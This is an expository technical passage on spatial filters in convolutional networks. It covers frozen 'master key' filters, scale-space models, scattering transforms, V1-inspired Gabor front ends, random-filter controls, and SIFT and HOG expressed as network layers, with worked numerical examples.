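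The training images also matter. ConvMixer's kernels showed no clear patterns after training on CIFAR-10 or on only ten ImageNet classes, though the researchers deliberately let the network overfit in the ten-class run. A depthwise design alone is therefore not enough to produce Gaussian-like filters, which is evidence against explaining learned filters by the mathematics of convolution alone. However, ConvMixer is a weak test case because its kernels are noisy even after training on all of ImageNet.

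### Moving frozen filters between networks

If deep spatial filters are general-purpose, a network should be able to use filters trained for another task. But in 2014 Jason Yosinski and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a network reused more whole layers from another task. They trained a network on the half of ImageNet showing man-made objects, then froze its first few layers and trained the rest on the half showing natural objects.

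Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt but moved and froze only the depthwise filters. Accuracy on natural objects was 86.9%, the same as for a network trained normally. Shuffling the filters randomly across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. Repeating the filters of the first three layers through the rest of the network gave 86.9% again.

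Babaiee and colleagues conclude that deep filters are general, against the common view that filters become more specialised with depth. But their ConvNeXt experiment left the weights that mix channels free to adapt, while Yosinski's experiment froze those weights too. Their test with ResNet50, an ordinary convolutional network, is a closer comparison. ResNet50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy when all 49 convolution layers were transferred and frozen. Smaller ResNets lost considerably more.

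They also tried freezing only the mixing weights, but this test was inconclusive. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, a small ConvNeXt reached 87.6% accuracy with normal training. Retraining it around its own frozen depthwise filters gave 87.3%, and retraining it around its own frozen mixing weights gave 63.6%. Since the mixing weights came from the same dataset, specialisation to a different dataset cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers suspect that the remaining weights are hard to train once the mixing weights are fixed.

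Transfers between datasets worked best when the source dataset was large, even if its subject was unrelated. On Oxford Pets, which has about 4,000 training images of cats and dogs, the small ConvNeXt reached 52.4% accuracy with filters already trained on those images and 61.9% with filters from Food-101. Filters from Pets lowered accuracy on Food-101 by 9.1 points. The quality of learned filters thus varies with the training dataset, and small datasets seem to produce worse ones.

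### From thousands of filters to eight

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, asked how many different filters a network needs. They sampled 50 patterns from an autoencoder and replaced each filter of a trained network with a·f + b, where f is the closest pattern and the numbers a and b are chosen for the best fit. They then removed patterns one at a time, each time dropping the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight were left. A second search among close variants of the best ten produced the final eight.

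The Tiny version of ConvNeXtV2 has 6,624 depthwise filters, and its first choice is right for 83.0% of ImageNet images. Replacing every filter with a version of one of the eight patterns, without retraining, lowered this accuracy to 76.7%. Using eight random patterns instead gave 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. The eight patterns found by the search also worked in HorNet, where accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.0%, so they suit more than one network.

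Adding the constant b to all 49 weights adds b times the sum of the inputs under the window, so each replacement filter is a blend of one pattern and a flat 7×7 average. In the eighth pattern, for example, the centre weight is 0.92, its four nearest neighbours are about 0.15, and most of the others are about −0.04. These weights sum to zero, and the pattern acts as a spot detector. Adding about 0.04 to every weight turns it into a blur.

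The researchers then trained networks with the eight patterns frozen and only the constants free to change. The Tiny network reached 82.7%, compared with 82.9% for the fully trained version with extra pretraining and 82.5% without it. The frozen patterns helped most where there was too little data to learn good filters. On Oxford Pets, they raised the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt from 36.3% to 66.4%, compared with 56.0% using filters transferred from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they lowered its accuracy from 96.9% to 96.3%.

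### Eight formulas

The eight patterns were still learned filters, with small irregularities towards their borders. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced them with formulas from scale-space theory. For the pixel grid, they used a discrete version of the Gaussian, T(m, n), and differences between neighbouring values instead of derivatives. In the table, m counts pixels horizontally and n vertically. The last column shows how many of the Tiny network's learned filters were closest to each model.

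| Filter | Model | Width σ, horizontal / vertical | Learned filters assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T(m, n+1) − T(m, n) | 0.64 / 0.58 | 164 |
| 2 | T(m, n) − T(m−1, n) | 0.59 / 0.64 | 132 |
| 3 | T(m, n) − T(m, n−1) | 0.69 / 0.67 | 211 |
| 4 | T(m+1, n) − T(m, n) | 0.76 / 0.46 | 167 |
| 5 | [T(m+1, n) − T(m−1, n)] / 2 | 1.11 / 0.95 | 154 |
| 6 | [T(m, n+1) − T(m, n−1)] / 2 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 705 |
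| 7 | Single pixel − 0.52 · Laplacian of T | about 0.65 in both | 915 |
| 8 | T(m, n) | 0.61 / 0.60 | 4,176 |

Filters 1 to 4 compare adjacent pixels and sit about half a pixel off centre. Filters 5 and 6 are centred first derivatives with slightly more blur. Filter 7 sharpens its input by subtracting a Laplacian, and Filter 8 blurs it. Blur filters account for 63% of the total and the six derivative filters together for 23%.

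The blur is slight. With a width of 0.6, Filter 8 puts about half its weight on the centre pixel and 9% on each of the four nearest neighbours. None of the fitted widths is much above one pixel, whereas a classical scale-space system would use a wide range of widths. ConvNeXt reaches larger scales by shrinking the feature maps between stages. A pixel in the last stage corresponds to 32 pixels of the original image, so the same small filter covers a much larger area there. Classical image pyramids similarly apply small filters to repeatedly shrunken images.

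All the derivatives are horizontal or vertical, in contrast to a Gabor bank with its evenly spaced orientations. In principle this is no limitation, because a derivative in any direction φ is a weighted sum of the two:

∂<sub>φ</sub> = cos φ · ∂<sub>x</sub> + sin φ · ∂<sub>y</sub>

The off-centre filters can also produce second derivatives. Filter 4 minus Filter 2 gives T(m+1, n) − 2T(m, n) + T(m−1, n) when both have the same blur. However, Lindeberg and colleagues note that each depthwise filter works on a different feature map, so a network does not combine the filters directly in this way. The formulas only describe what the whole set of filters could represent.

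The researchers tried six ways of choosing the widths and tested each by substituting the resulting formulas into the trained network. Matching how far each filter spreads from its centre worked best, giving an accuracy of 65.7% without retraining. The more obvious approach, minimising the squared difference between the weights, gave at most 63.8%, so the filter with the closest weights is not always the best substitute.

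The eight learned patterns had given 76.7% in the same kind of test, so replacing them with formulas lowered the score by 11 points. Reducing 6,624 filters to eight patterns had lowered it by only about 6. The irregularities that the formulas leave out clearly matter to a network whose other weights have adapted to them.

Training the other weights around the frozen formulas recovered almost all the lost accuracy. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 82.7% for the eight frozen learned patterns and 82.8% for the original network. Letting the formulas' widths change during training raised accuracy only to 82.6%, although the widths of the blur filters came to vary widely.

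### What the frozen filters inherited

The network with frozen formulas started with two advantages, although Lindeberg and colleagues describe it as trained from scratch. They chose which of the eight filters each channel got by matching every filter in a fully trained network to its closest model. The remaining weights started from a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Its spatial filters were free to change during pretraining, so the mixing weights had already adapted to learned filters.

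The result therefore shows that a network can do without exact learned shapes once learning has determined where each type of filter goes, but not that someone could have chosen the whole arrangement from scale-space theory. A stricter test would randomly assign the eight filters and randomly initialize all other weights.

The shuffling experiment suggests that the arrangement may not matter much, since random reordering lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points and the untransferred weights started from random values. But the experiment used the full variety of learned filters and only half of ImageNet. The shapes also lack a matching control, because the random patterns that gave 0.1% accuracy were put into a trained network without retraining. A network trained around frozen random filters might do far better.

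### Spatial weights and mixing weights

One reason retraining can repair so much is that the spatial filters are a very small part of the network. In the third stage of the Tiny network, each block has 384 channels. After the depthwise step, one pointwise layer expands them to 1,536 channels, and after a non-linearity another reduces them to 384 again. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the weights are:

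```
spatial filters     7 × 7 × 384                        =    18,816
channel mixing      384 × 1,536  +  1,536 × 384        = 1,179,648
```

The spatial filters account for 1.6% of these weights. The whole network has 6,624 such filters with 49 weights each, for a total of about 325,000 weights, or a little over 1% of its 28 million. Freezing the filters therefore leaves almost all of the network's weights trainable.

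Most of the spatial filters in these networks are slight blurs, first derivatives or Laplacian-like sharpening filters, whose shapes designers of classical systems had used for decades. The networks differ from those systems in how they combine the filter outputs. A classical system might compute two derivatives and combine them by a fixed formula, such as gradient magnitude. A ConvNeXt block combines its filtered maps using more than a million weights set by training, and scale-space theory does not predict their values.

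## Networks built with fixed filters

Freezing eight learned patterns in ConvNeXtV2 reduced its accuracy very little, but both the patterns and their places in the network came from earlier training. Other researchers have taken filters from mathematics or neuroscience and trained the rest of a network around them. The loss in accuracy depends largely on which parts of the network are still trained. Random filters can also do well when fixed in the same way, so good accuracy with designed filters is only limited evidence that their design helps.

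### The scattering transform

The scattering transform is a convolutional network without trained weights. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, used it to classify handwritten digits and textures. It starts by convolving the image x with a bank of wavelets, which are small filters made by scaling and rotating a single pattern. The usual pattern is the Morlet wavelet:

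ψ(u) = C<sub>1</sub> (e<sup>iξ·u</sup> − C<sub>2</sub>) · exp(−|u|²/2σ²)

Here u is the position, ξ sets the frequency and direction of the wave, and C<sub>2</sub> makes the weights sum to zero, so a flat patch gives no response. The complex exponential combines two Gabor-like filters whose phases are 90 degrees apart.

The next step takes the modulus of each response, √(a² + b²), where a and b are the outputs of the two filters. If stripes with a wavelength of 6 pixels slide past, a and b, scaled to a maximum of 1, might start at 1 and 0. They would be 0.50 and 0.87 after one pixel, and 0 and 1 after a pixel and a half. The modulus is 1 in all three cases, so it detects the stripes wherever they are. A network with ReLUs achieves this by adding up the outputs of filters with opposite phases.

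The transform then averages the modulus with a Gaussian window about 2<sup>J</sup> pixels wide and keeps one value per window:

S<sub>1</sub> = |x ∗ ψ<sub>j,θ</sub>| ∗ φ<sub>J</sub>

There is one such map for each scale j and orientation θ. Without the modulus, averaging would be useless, because positive and negative responses would cancel. Bruna and Mallat point out that these first-order coefficients are close to SIFT descriptors if the wavelets are Gaussian derivatives in eight directions.

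Averaging discards the way the responses varied inside the window. To recover some of this, the transform applies the same steps to the modulus map before averaging it, using a coarser wavelet:

S<sub>2</sub> = | |x ∗ ψ<sub>j₁,θ₁</sub>| ∗ ψ<sub>j₂,θ₂</sub> | ∗ φ<sub>J</sub>

If fine stripes come in bunches, the first-order coefficients S<sub>1</sub> measure the stripes and the second-order coefficients S<sub>2</sub> measure the spacing of the bunches. Bruna and Mallat compared two textures that had equal strength at every frequency. The first texture was no further from the average of the second than the second's own samples were when they used first-order coefficients, but its squared distance was five times that of those samples when they used second-order coefficients.

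Two rounds are usually enough, because little of the image's energy (the sum of squared values) is left for a third. In a set of ordinary photographs, with 16-pixel windows, the plain average holds 61.5% of the energy, the first-round coefficients 33.9%, the second-round 4.1% and the third-round 0.2%. With four scales and eight orientations, two rounds give each colour channel 1 + 32 + 384 = 417 coefficients per window. A 224×224-pixel colour photograph therefore becomes a 14×14 grid with 1,251 numbers at each position.

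### Stability to small deformations

Two photographs of the same object rarely line up exactly. Let τ(u) be the distance and direction in which a deformation moves the point u, and let x′ be the deformed image. Mallat proved in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) that scattering changes little if the deformation is small. For a transform with m rounds, the bound is

‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (2<sup>−J</sup> · max|τ| + max|∇τ|)

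apart from a further term that is negligible for smooth deformations. The first term in the brackets compares the largest movement with the window size. The second measures how much the movement differs between neighbouring points, which is the amount of stretching or bending.

With 16-pixel windows, shifting the whole image by one pixel makes the first term 1/16 and the second 0. Stretching a 200-pixel-wide image by 1% about its centre also moves the edges by one pixel, so the first term is again 1/16, but the second is 0.01. Larger windows reduce only the first term.

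The strengths of an image's frequencies, found with a Fourier transform, also stay the same when the image shifts, but even a small stretch can change them substantially. A 1% stretch moves a frequency of 10 cycles by 0.1 cycles and a frequency of 1,000 cycles by 10, enough to move it outside the range of a narrow frequency detector. A wavelet tuned to a higher frequency responds to a proportionally wider range, so it still detects the frequency after the stretch.

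The guarantee covers only geometry. A program that output zero for every image would satisfy the inequality, so a useful feature must also preserve the differences between categories, such as two breeds of dog, which the inequality does not ensure.

### Scattering with learned layers on top

In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) tested how much of a trained network they could replace with scattering. In one design, three learned layers of 1×1 convolutions processed each 16-pixel window separately, and fully connected layers then combined the windows. In another, a ten-layer residual network (ResNet), which has shortcuts around its layers, took the scattering coefficients as input.

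Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, replaced the three 1×1 layers with an operation that is easier to analyse. For the scattering coefficients β at each position, it finds non-negative numbers α that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ · Σ α<sub>m</sub>

This is sparse coding, as in Olshausen and Field's experiment, except that training adjusted the dictionary D to improve classification. Only about 4% of the numbers in α were non-zero, and the approximation Dα left out nearly half of the energy in the scattering coefficients. Classifying from Dα was still much more accurate than classifying from the scattering coefficients directly. This means that much of the information scattering preserves is unhelpful for this task.

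Both studies applied the wavelets before any learned layers. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) alternated the two in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*. At each scale, their network applies fixed wavelets and a ReLU, then learned 1×1 layers that mix the channels, and passes the result to the next set of wavelets. All of its spatial filters before the final classifier are therefore fixed.

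The table gives the share of ImageNet images for which each network's first choice was right. AlexNet's figure varies slightly with the implementation.

| Fixed part | Trained part | Accuracy | Fully learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, 16-pixel windows | Linear classifier | 26.1% | AlexNet, 56.5% |
| Scattering, 16-pixel windows | AlexNet-style classifier | 42.0% | AlexNet, 56.5% |
| Scattering, 16-pixel windows | Three 1×1 layers, then classifier | 57.0% | AlexNet, 56.9% |
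| Scattering, 16-pixel windows | Channel reduction, one dictionary, then classifier | 59.2% | AlexNet, 56.5% |
| Scattering, 8-pixel windows | Ten-layer ResNet | 68.7% | ResNet-18, 68.9% |
| Wavelets at every scale | 1×1 layers after each, then linear classifier | 70.3% | ResNet-18, 69.8% |

Fixed features with a simple classifier do badly on ImageNet. Adding layers that learn to mix channels recovers the lost accuracy, even though those layers learn no spatial filters. Oyallon and colleagues found that the first of their three 1×1 layers responded mostly to slow variation across the orientation channels. This layer partly averages over orientation, so a small local rotation changes its output less. The network thus learned an invariance that scattering lacks by using the known order of the wavelet channels.

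The match with ResNet-18 has held up, and slides by Guth describe a later version that reaches the same accuracy with 11 layers and no learned spatial filters or biases. Replacing the modulus with non-linearities that keep the phase lowered that network's accuracy considerably. But ResNet-18 was small even in 2017, when a 200-layer ResNet reached 78.3%. On CIFAR-10, Oyallon's hybrid reached 93.1%, compared with 96.0% for a good learned network. *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still describes a significant gap between hybrids and fully trained networks.

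Fixed spatial filters may not cause that gap, since ConvNeXtV2 did almost as well with filters frozen to scale-space formulas. Theorists are still studying which fixed filters to use. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks on Low-Dimensional Datasets* (2026) treats the choice as a problem of finding the filters that maximise a network's capacity to separate the points of a given dataset.

### Gabor filters modelled on the visual cortex

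A fixed first layer can also be intended to protect a network against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that people barely notice but that can make the network misclassify it. Some neuroscientists suspected that a first stage closer to the brain's would help. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 trained networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. The better a network's features predicted the recordings, the better it withstood weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

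VOneNet replaces a network's first block with a fixed model of V1. Its 512 channels use Gabor filters whose orientations, sizes and frequencies follow measurements from monkeys. Half the channels imitate simple cells with a ReLU, and the other half imitate complex cells by combining two filters 90 degrees apart in phase, much as the scattering modulus does. The block then adds random noise to every response, with a variance equal to the response, because real neurons vary in roughly this way. A learned 1×1 layer connects the block to the rest of the network.

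Dapello and colleagues tested the networks on clean ImageNet photographs, on images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, and against white-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the network's weights to find the most damaging small change to the pixels. The last row of the table is based on the differences they report.

| Network | Clean | Degraded | White-box attack |
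|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| ResNet50 trained on attacked images | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| ResNet50 with V1 block | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| ResNet50 with V1 block, no added noise | 74.3% | 41.5% | 20.5% |

The full V1 block protected against attacks nearly as well as training on attacked images did, and it reduced accuracy on clean images much less. Without the noise, the gain against attacks fell from 35 points to about four. But adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of the V1 block's total improvement on attacked and degraded images, so the filters and the noise evidently work better together.

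The Gabor filters' separate contribution is clearer on degraded images. The version without noise scored 2.7 points higher than ResNet50 on these images, though 1.3 points lower on clean ones. Removing the filters for the finest detail from the full V1 block raised accuracy on degraded images by 1.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.7. Some of the robustness may therefore come from ignoring fine detail, which noise and blur affect most.

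The exact biological settings mattered less. Drawing the Gabor parameters evenly from the biological range, rather than from their measured distribution in monkeys, lowered accuracy on degraded images by 1.1 points and barely changed accuracy under attack. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), which tested networks on the 64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet, puts more weight on the biological match.

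Evans, Malhotra and Bowers reported in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (2022) that fixed banks of Gabor filters made their networks more tolerant of noise and improved accuracy by around 20–35% on test images of a different kind from the training images.

Later work also models the stages of visual processing before the cortex. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), a retina-like front end raised robustness by 12.3% relative to the standard network, and adding a V1 block raised the gain to 18.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly. The V1 block had no noise added to its responses, so the improvement on degraded images does not depend on such noise.

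### Random filters as a control

Trained layers can adapt to their input, so almost any filters might have worked as well as Gabor filters or wavelets. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) tested this in *The Power of Linear Combinations* by leaving the spatial filters at their random initial values and training everything else.

The results depended on the architecture. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 35 points. Networks that have a 1×1 convolution after each spatial one in their main blocks, such as ResNet50 and MobileNet, lost only 3 to 8. The 1×1 layer can combine poor filters into useful ones. Take three arbitrary one-row filters:

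```
a = (1, 2, 0)      b = (0, 1, 1)      c = (2, 0, 1)

-0.6·a + 1.2·b - 0.2·c = (-1, 0, 1)
```

The combination is the simple gradient filter from the start of the report. Any three rows work equally well if none is a linear combination of the other two. In ResNet50, normalisation and a ReLU come between the filters and the 1×1 layer, so the result is not an exact linear combination of the filters.

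To study the effect without that interference, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial layer with a larger set of filters followed directly by a learned 1×1 layer. The expansion factor is the number of spatial filters per output channel. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18.

| Expansion factor | Frozen random filters | Trained filters |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no added 1×1 layers | 37.9% | 72.6% |
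| 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

With enough mixing, networks with frozen random filters came within 0.2 points of the original trained network. On CIFAR-10, with an expansion factor of 128, they slightly outperformed it, at 91.9% against 91.6%. At the highest expansion factors, they also withstood weak attacks better than the original network, so robustness can improve without Gabor-shaped filters. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that the improvement is smaller than the gain from training on attacked images.

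The near-perfect scores are not very surprising, because a wide enough layer can combine its random filters into any spatial filter. A 3×3 filter over 64 input channels has 576 weights, so any such filter is a weighted sum of 576 linearly independent random filters. A layer with 64 outputs has 576 random filters at an expansion factor of 9. From that factor up, training the 1×1 layer is another way of learning the spatial filters. The losses of 3 to 8 points in unmodified networks are a better estimate of how much random filters lower the score.

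Learned mixing is essential to these results. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies for networks whose convolution filters stayed random, with no 1×1 layers to recombine their outputs. The random network reached 66.5% with one layer and 74.8% with three, compared with 68.1% and 89.3% for the learned network. Zarka and colleagues got 72.3% from a linear classifier on wavelet scattering coefficients. The two set-ups differ too much to rank, but wavelets have no obvious advantage over random filters here.

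In Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments on CIFAR-10, the gap between random and learned filters grew as the filters went from 3×3 to 9×9, although it closed again with enough mixing. Large learned filters vary mainly near their centres and are almost constant further out, whereas random weights vary equally everywhere, and their combinations never became as sharp. Gaussian derivatives and Gabor filters also fade towards the border, so designed filters should have a greater advantage over random ones at large sizes.

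None of these experiments is an exact control for scattering or VOneNet. An exact control would use random filters in the same architecture, with the same non-linearities, noise and number of channels. Until someone makes that comparison, the hybrids' accuracy shows that a network can learn to work with fixed wavelet filters, but it doesn't establish that wavelets are the right choice.

### Small datasets and private training

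Like the frozen patterns in ConvNeXt, scattering helps most on small datasets. Oyallon and colleagues trained a learned 16-layer network and a 12-layer hybrid on small parts of CIFAR-10. With 100 images, the learned network reached 34.7% accuracy and the hybrid 38.9%. With 500 images, they reached 46.5% and 54.7%. With 1,000, the hybrid's lead had shrunk to two points, at 62.0% against 60.0%. With the full 50,000, the best learned networks were ahead.

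Privacy requirements can make a large dataset behave like a small one. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. In its basic form, with a privacy budget ε, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1. The usual training method caps each example's influence on a weight update and adds random noise to the total. Each update uses up more of the budget, so features that let a classifier learn in fewer updates are valuable.

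Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, trained linear classifiers on scattering coefficients under these conditions. At moderate privacy budgets, the classifiers significantly outperformed deep networks trained on pixels, even though they had more trainable weights. The deep networks needed about ten times as much private data to overtake them. Scattering features also made non-private training converge faster at low learning rates, which supports the explanation that their advantage in private training was speed.

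Tramèr and Boneh also said that features learned from similar public images could beat the designed ones. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) found that features learned without labels, before private training, were more effective than scattering. The 2020 result therefore still applies where no suitable pretraining data exists, but it is no longer a general argument for designed features.

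### HOG as a training target

Designed features can also guide training without being part of the finished network. MaskFeat, which Chen Wei and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides parts of an image or video and trains a network to predict the HOG features of the hidden parts. This training sets all the network's filters and needs no labels, and the network can then be trained further on a recognition task. Of the five kinds of target the researchers compared, HOG worked particularly well for the amount of computation it required, and its local contrast normalisation was essential. A network that predicts raw pixels must also get the brightness of each hidden patch right, even though brightness is a poor guide to what the object is. HOG removes most of that variation.

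*Deep Edge Filter* (2025), subtitled "Return of the Human-Crafted Layer in Deep Learning", adds a hand-designed filter inside the network. The filter subtracts a blurred copy of a layer's feature maps from the originals, which keeps sharp changes and removes slow variation. Classical systems applied the same operation to pixels to bring out edges. Here it acts on learned features, with the aim of making them work better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

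## SIFT and HOG written as convolutional networks

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, rewrote SIFT and HOG as short stacks of neural network layers. They wanted to reconstruct images from descriptors by gradient descent on the pixels, which requires derivatives that neural network software calculates automatically. Every step of SIFT and HOG could be written as a standard layer except part of the step that sorts image gradients by direction.

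### The SIFT descriptor

David Lowe developed SIFT to find the same physical point in different photographs. A separate detector first picks out distinctive points and gives each one a position, a size and a main direction. The descriptor then summarises the patch around the point in 128 numbers:

1. The program blurs the image to suit the size of the point and computes the gradient at 16×16 positions around it. It measures positions and angles relative to the main direction, so rotating the photograph does not change the descriptor.
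2. It multiplies each gradient's magnitude by a Gaussian weight whose σ is half the width of the patch. Gradients near the border count for less because they suffer most when the patch is slightly misplaced.
3. It divides the patch into 4×4 cells and adds up the gradients in each cell in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 totals. An edge can move within a cell without changing the totals much.
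4. It shares each gradient between the nearest cells and directions, in proportion to how close they are. Without this sharing, the totals would jump whenever an edge crossed a boundary.
5. It divides the 128 numbers by their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling the contrast of the patch then has no effect.
6. It lowers every number above 0.2 to 0.2 and rescales the list to length 1. Glare or a saturated camera sensor can greatly change the magnitude of a few gradients but is less likely to change their direction.

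As an example of the last step, suppose one total is 9, sixteen are 3 and the rest are 0. The length is √(81 + 144) = 15, so normalisation gives 0.6 and 0.2. Clamping lowers the 0.6 to 0.2, and rescaling then raises all seventeen nonzero numbers to 0.24. The strongest gradient, which was three times each of the other sixteen, now counts the same as they do.

The numbers of cells and directions are a compromise. A single histogram for the whole patch was very poor at telling points apart, but using more than 4×4 cells and eight directions could make matching worse because the descriptor became more sensitive to distortion. The idea of letting gradients shift came from a model of complex cells in the visual cortex. In simulations with that model, letting gradients shift raised recognition of objects rotated by 20 degrees in depth from 35% to 94%.

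### HOG cells and blocks

HOG does not rotate its grid of cells to follow the image, so vertical and horizontal edges always go into different bins. In a colour image, the original version computes a gradient for each colour channel and keeps the strongest one at each pixel.

HOG normalises contrast in blocks of neighbouring cells. When the blocks are 2×2 cells and overlap, every cell away from the border belongs to four blocks, and the original descriptor keeps all four normalised versions of the cell's histogram. A cell at the edge of a shadow is compared with its sunlit neighbours in some blocks and its dark ones in others. Keeping all four versions makes the descriptor longer but gives the classifier several measures of how strong an edge is relative to its surroundings.

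*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* reports near-perfect separation of people from other images on the pedestrian dataset then in use, so Dalal and Triggs built a harder one with over 1,800 annotated images of people in many poses.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a later variant of HOG from deformable part models, which averages the four versions of each cell instead of keeping them all. It has 18 bins for directions spaced 20 degrees apart around the full circle, and nine more that each combine two opposite directions. A combined bin responds equally to a dark coat against a white wall and a white coat against a dark wall. The variant also has four measures of texture, which Mahendran and Vedaldi left out for simplicity.

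### Directional filters and orientation bins

The first layer of the rewritten descriptors measures how fast brightness rises in each of K directions, with K = 8 for SIFT and K = 18 for HOG. Direction k has the unit vector u<sub>k</sub> = (cos 2πk/K, sin 2πk/K). As with the Gaussian derivatives, the filter for direction k is the sum of the horizontal and vertical gradient filters, G<sub>x</sub> and G<sub>y</sub>, weighted by the two components of u<sub>k</sub>.

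The filters below are the first three of SIFT's eight. Rows are numbered from top to bottom, so the 90-degree filter responds to brightness that increases down the image.

```
     0°                    45°                    90°
 0   0   0           0   -0.71    0           0  -1   0
-1   0   1         -0.71   0     0.71         0   0   0
 0   0   0           0    0.71    0           0   1   0
```

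If the gradient at a pixel is g, the output of filter k is the projection ⟨g, u<sub>k</sub>⟩, which is the length of g times the cosine of the angle between g and u<sub>k</sub>. The second step turns these projections into votes for the bins. SIFT divides each gradient between the two nearest directions:

h<sub>k</sub> = ‖g‖ · max(0, 1 − (K/2π) · arccos(⟨g, u<sub>k</sub>⟩ / ‖g‖))

The arccosine gives the angle between the gradient and the bin's direction. The vote decreases linearly from ‖g‖ when this angle is zero to 0 when the gradient points in the next bin's direction. The HOG variant gives the whole vote to the nearest direction, so h<sub>k</sub> = ‖g‖ if ⟨g, u<sub>k</sub>⟩ > ‖g‖ · cos(π/K), and otherwise h<sub>k</sub> = 0.

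Neither rule is a standard network operation. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore give an approximation to SIFT's rule that replaces the straight line with a piece of the cosine curve:

h<sub>k</sub> ≈ max(0, ⟨g, u<sub>k</sub>⟩ − a‖g‖) / (1 − a), where a = cos(2π/K)

This is a ReLU with an offset of a‖g‖. Dividing by the constant 1 − a only changes the scale.

For example, the gradient g = (3, 4) has length 5 and an angle of 53.1 degrees. With eight bins, that angle is 8.1 degrees from the 45-degree bin and 36.9 degrees from the 90-degree bin. The exact rule gives the 45-degree bin 5 × (1 − 8.1/45) = 4.10 and the 90-degree bin 5 × (1 − 36.9/45) = 0.90. For the approximation, a = 0.707 and the offset is 3.54, so the 45-degree bin gets (4.95 − 3.54)/0.293 = 4.83 and the 90-degree bin gets (4 − 3.54)/0.293 = 1.59.

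| Bin | Projection | Exact rule | ReLU with offset | ReLU without offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 45° | 4.95 | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.95 |
| 90° | 4.00 | 0.90 | 1.59 | 4.00 |
| 135° | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 180° to 315° | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approximate votes go to the right two bins but are too large. The exact votes always add up to the length of the gradient, here 5, while the approximate ones add up to 6.41. The excess is zero for a gradient that points exactly along a bin and 48% for one halfway between two bins. Because the excess depends on direction, normalisation cannot fully remove it when a block contains edges in several directions.

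### An offset that depends on gradient length

The ReLU is standard, but the offset a‖g‖ is not, because an ordinary unit subtracts a fixed bias. A bias of 3.54 would work for the gradient (3, 4) but not for other gradients in the same direction. For the faint gradient (0.6, 0.8), the largest projection is 0.99, so every bin would get zero. For the strong gradient (30, 40), four bins would get votes instead of two. Such a unit's selectivity depends on contrast, unlike SIFT's binning, which treats faint and strong edges alike.

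A conventional network can nevertheless approximate the offset with two ordinary layers, which is one more layer and somewhat less accurate than using the non-standard piece. For the gradient (3, 4), the eight projections after a plain ReLU add up to 12.66. Multiplying this by π/8 gives 4.97, close to the true length of 5, and the estimate is within about 5% for any other direction. The sum is a 1×1 convolution, so a second layer can subtract the right multiple of it from each projection and apply another ReLU. In the example, this gives 4.90 and 1.66 in the two bins and zero in the rest.

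### Pooling, blocks and clamping

The remaining steps need no new operations. To add up the votes in a cell, the network convolves each bin's map with a filter of fixed positive weights and keeps one output per cell. SIFT shares votes between neighbouring cells, so the weights fall off in a straight line from the centre of the cell. For cells four pixels wide, the weights along each axis are

```
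0.125   0.375   0.625   0.875   0.875   0.625   0.375   0.125
```

The filter is eight pixels wide, twice the width of the cell, because pixels in the neighbouring cells also contribute.

Another set of filters gathers the cells into blocks of 4×4 for SIFT or 2×2 for HOG. Each filter copies a single number, such as the 45-degree total of the top-left cell, into its own channel. The 128 numbers of a SIFT descriptor then sit at one position across 128 channels. This step can also apply SIFT's Gaussian weighting if the network weights whole cells instead of individual gradients, a shortcut that Mahendran and Vedaldi took from an existing SIFT program.

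Dividing each block by its length is a special case of AlexNet's normalisation formula, with the constant changed from 2 to 0, the factor from 0.0001 to 1, and the exponent from 0.75 to ½, and with the sum running over all the channels of the block instead of five. HOG normalises across neighbouring positions and AlexNet across channels, but the copying filters remove this difference by turning positions into channels.

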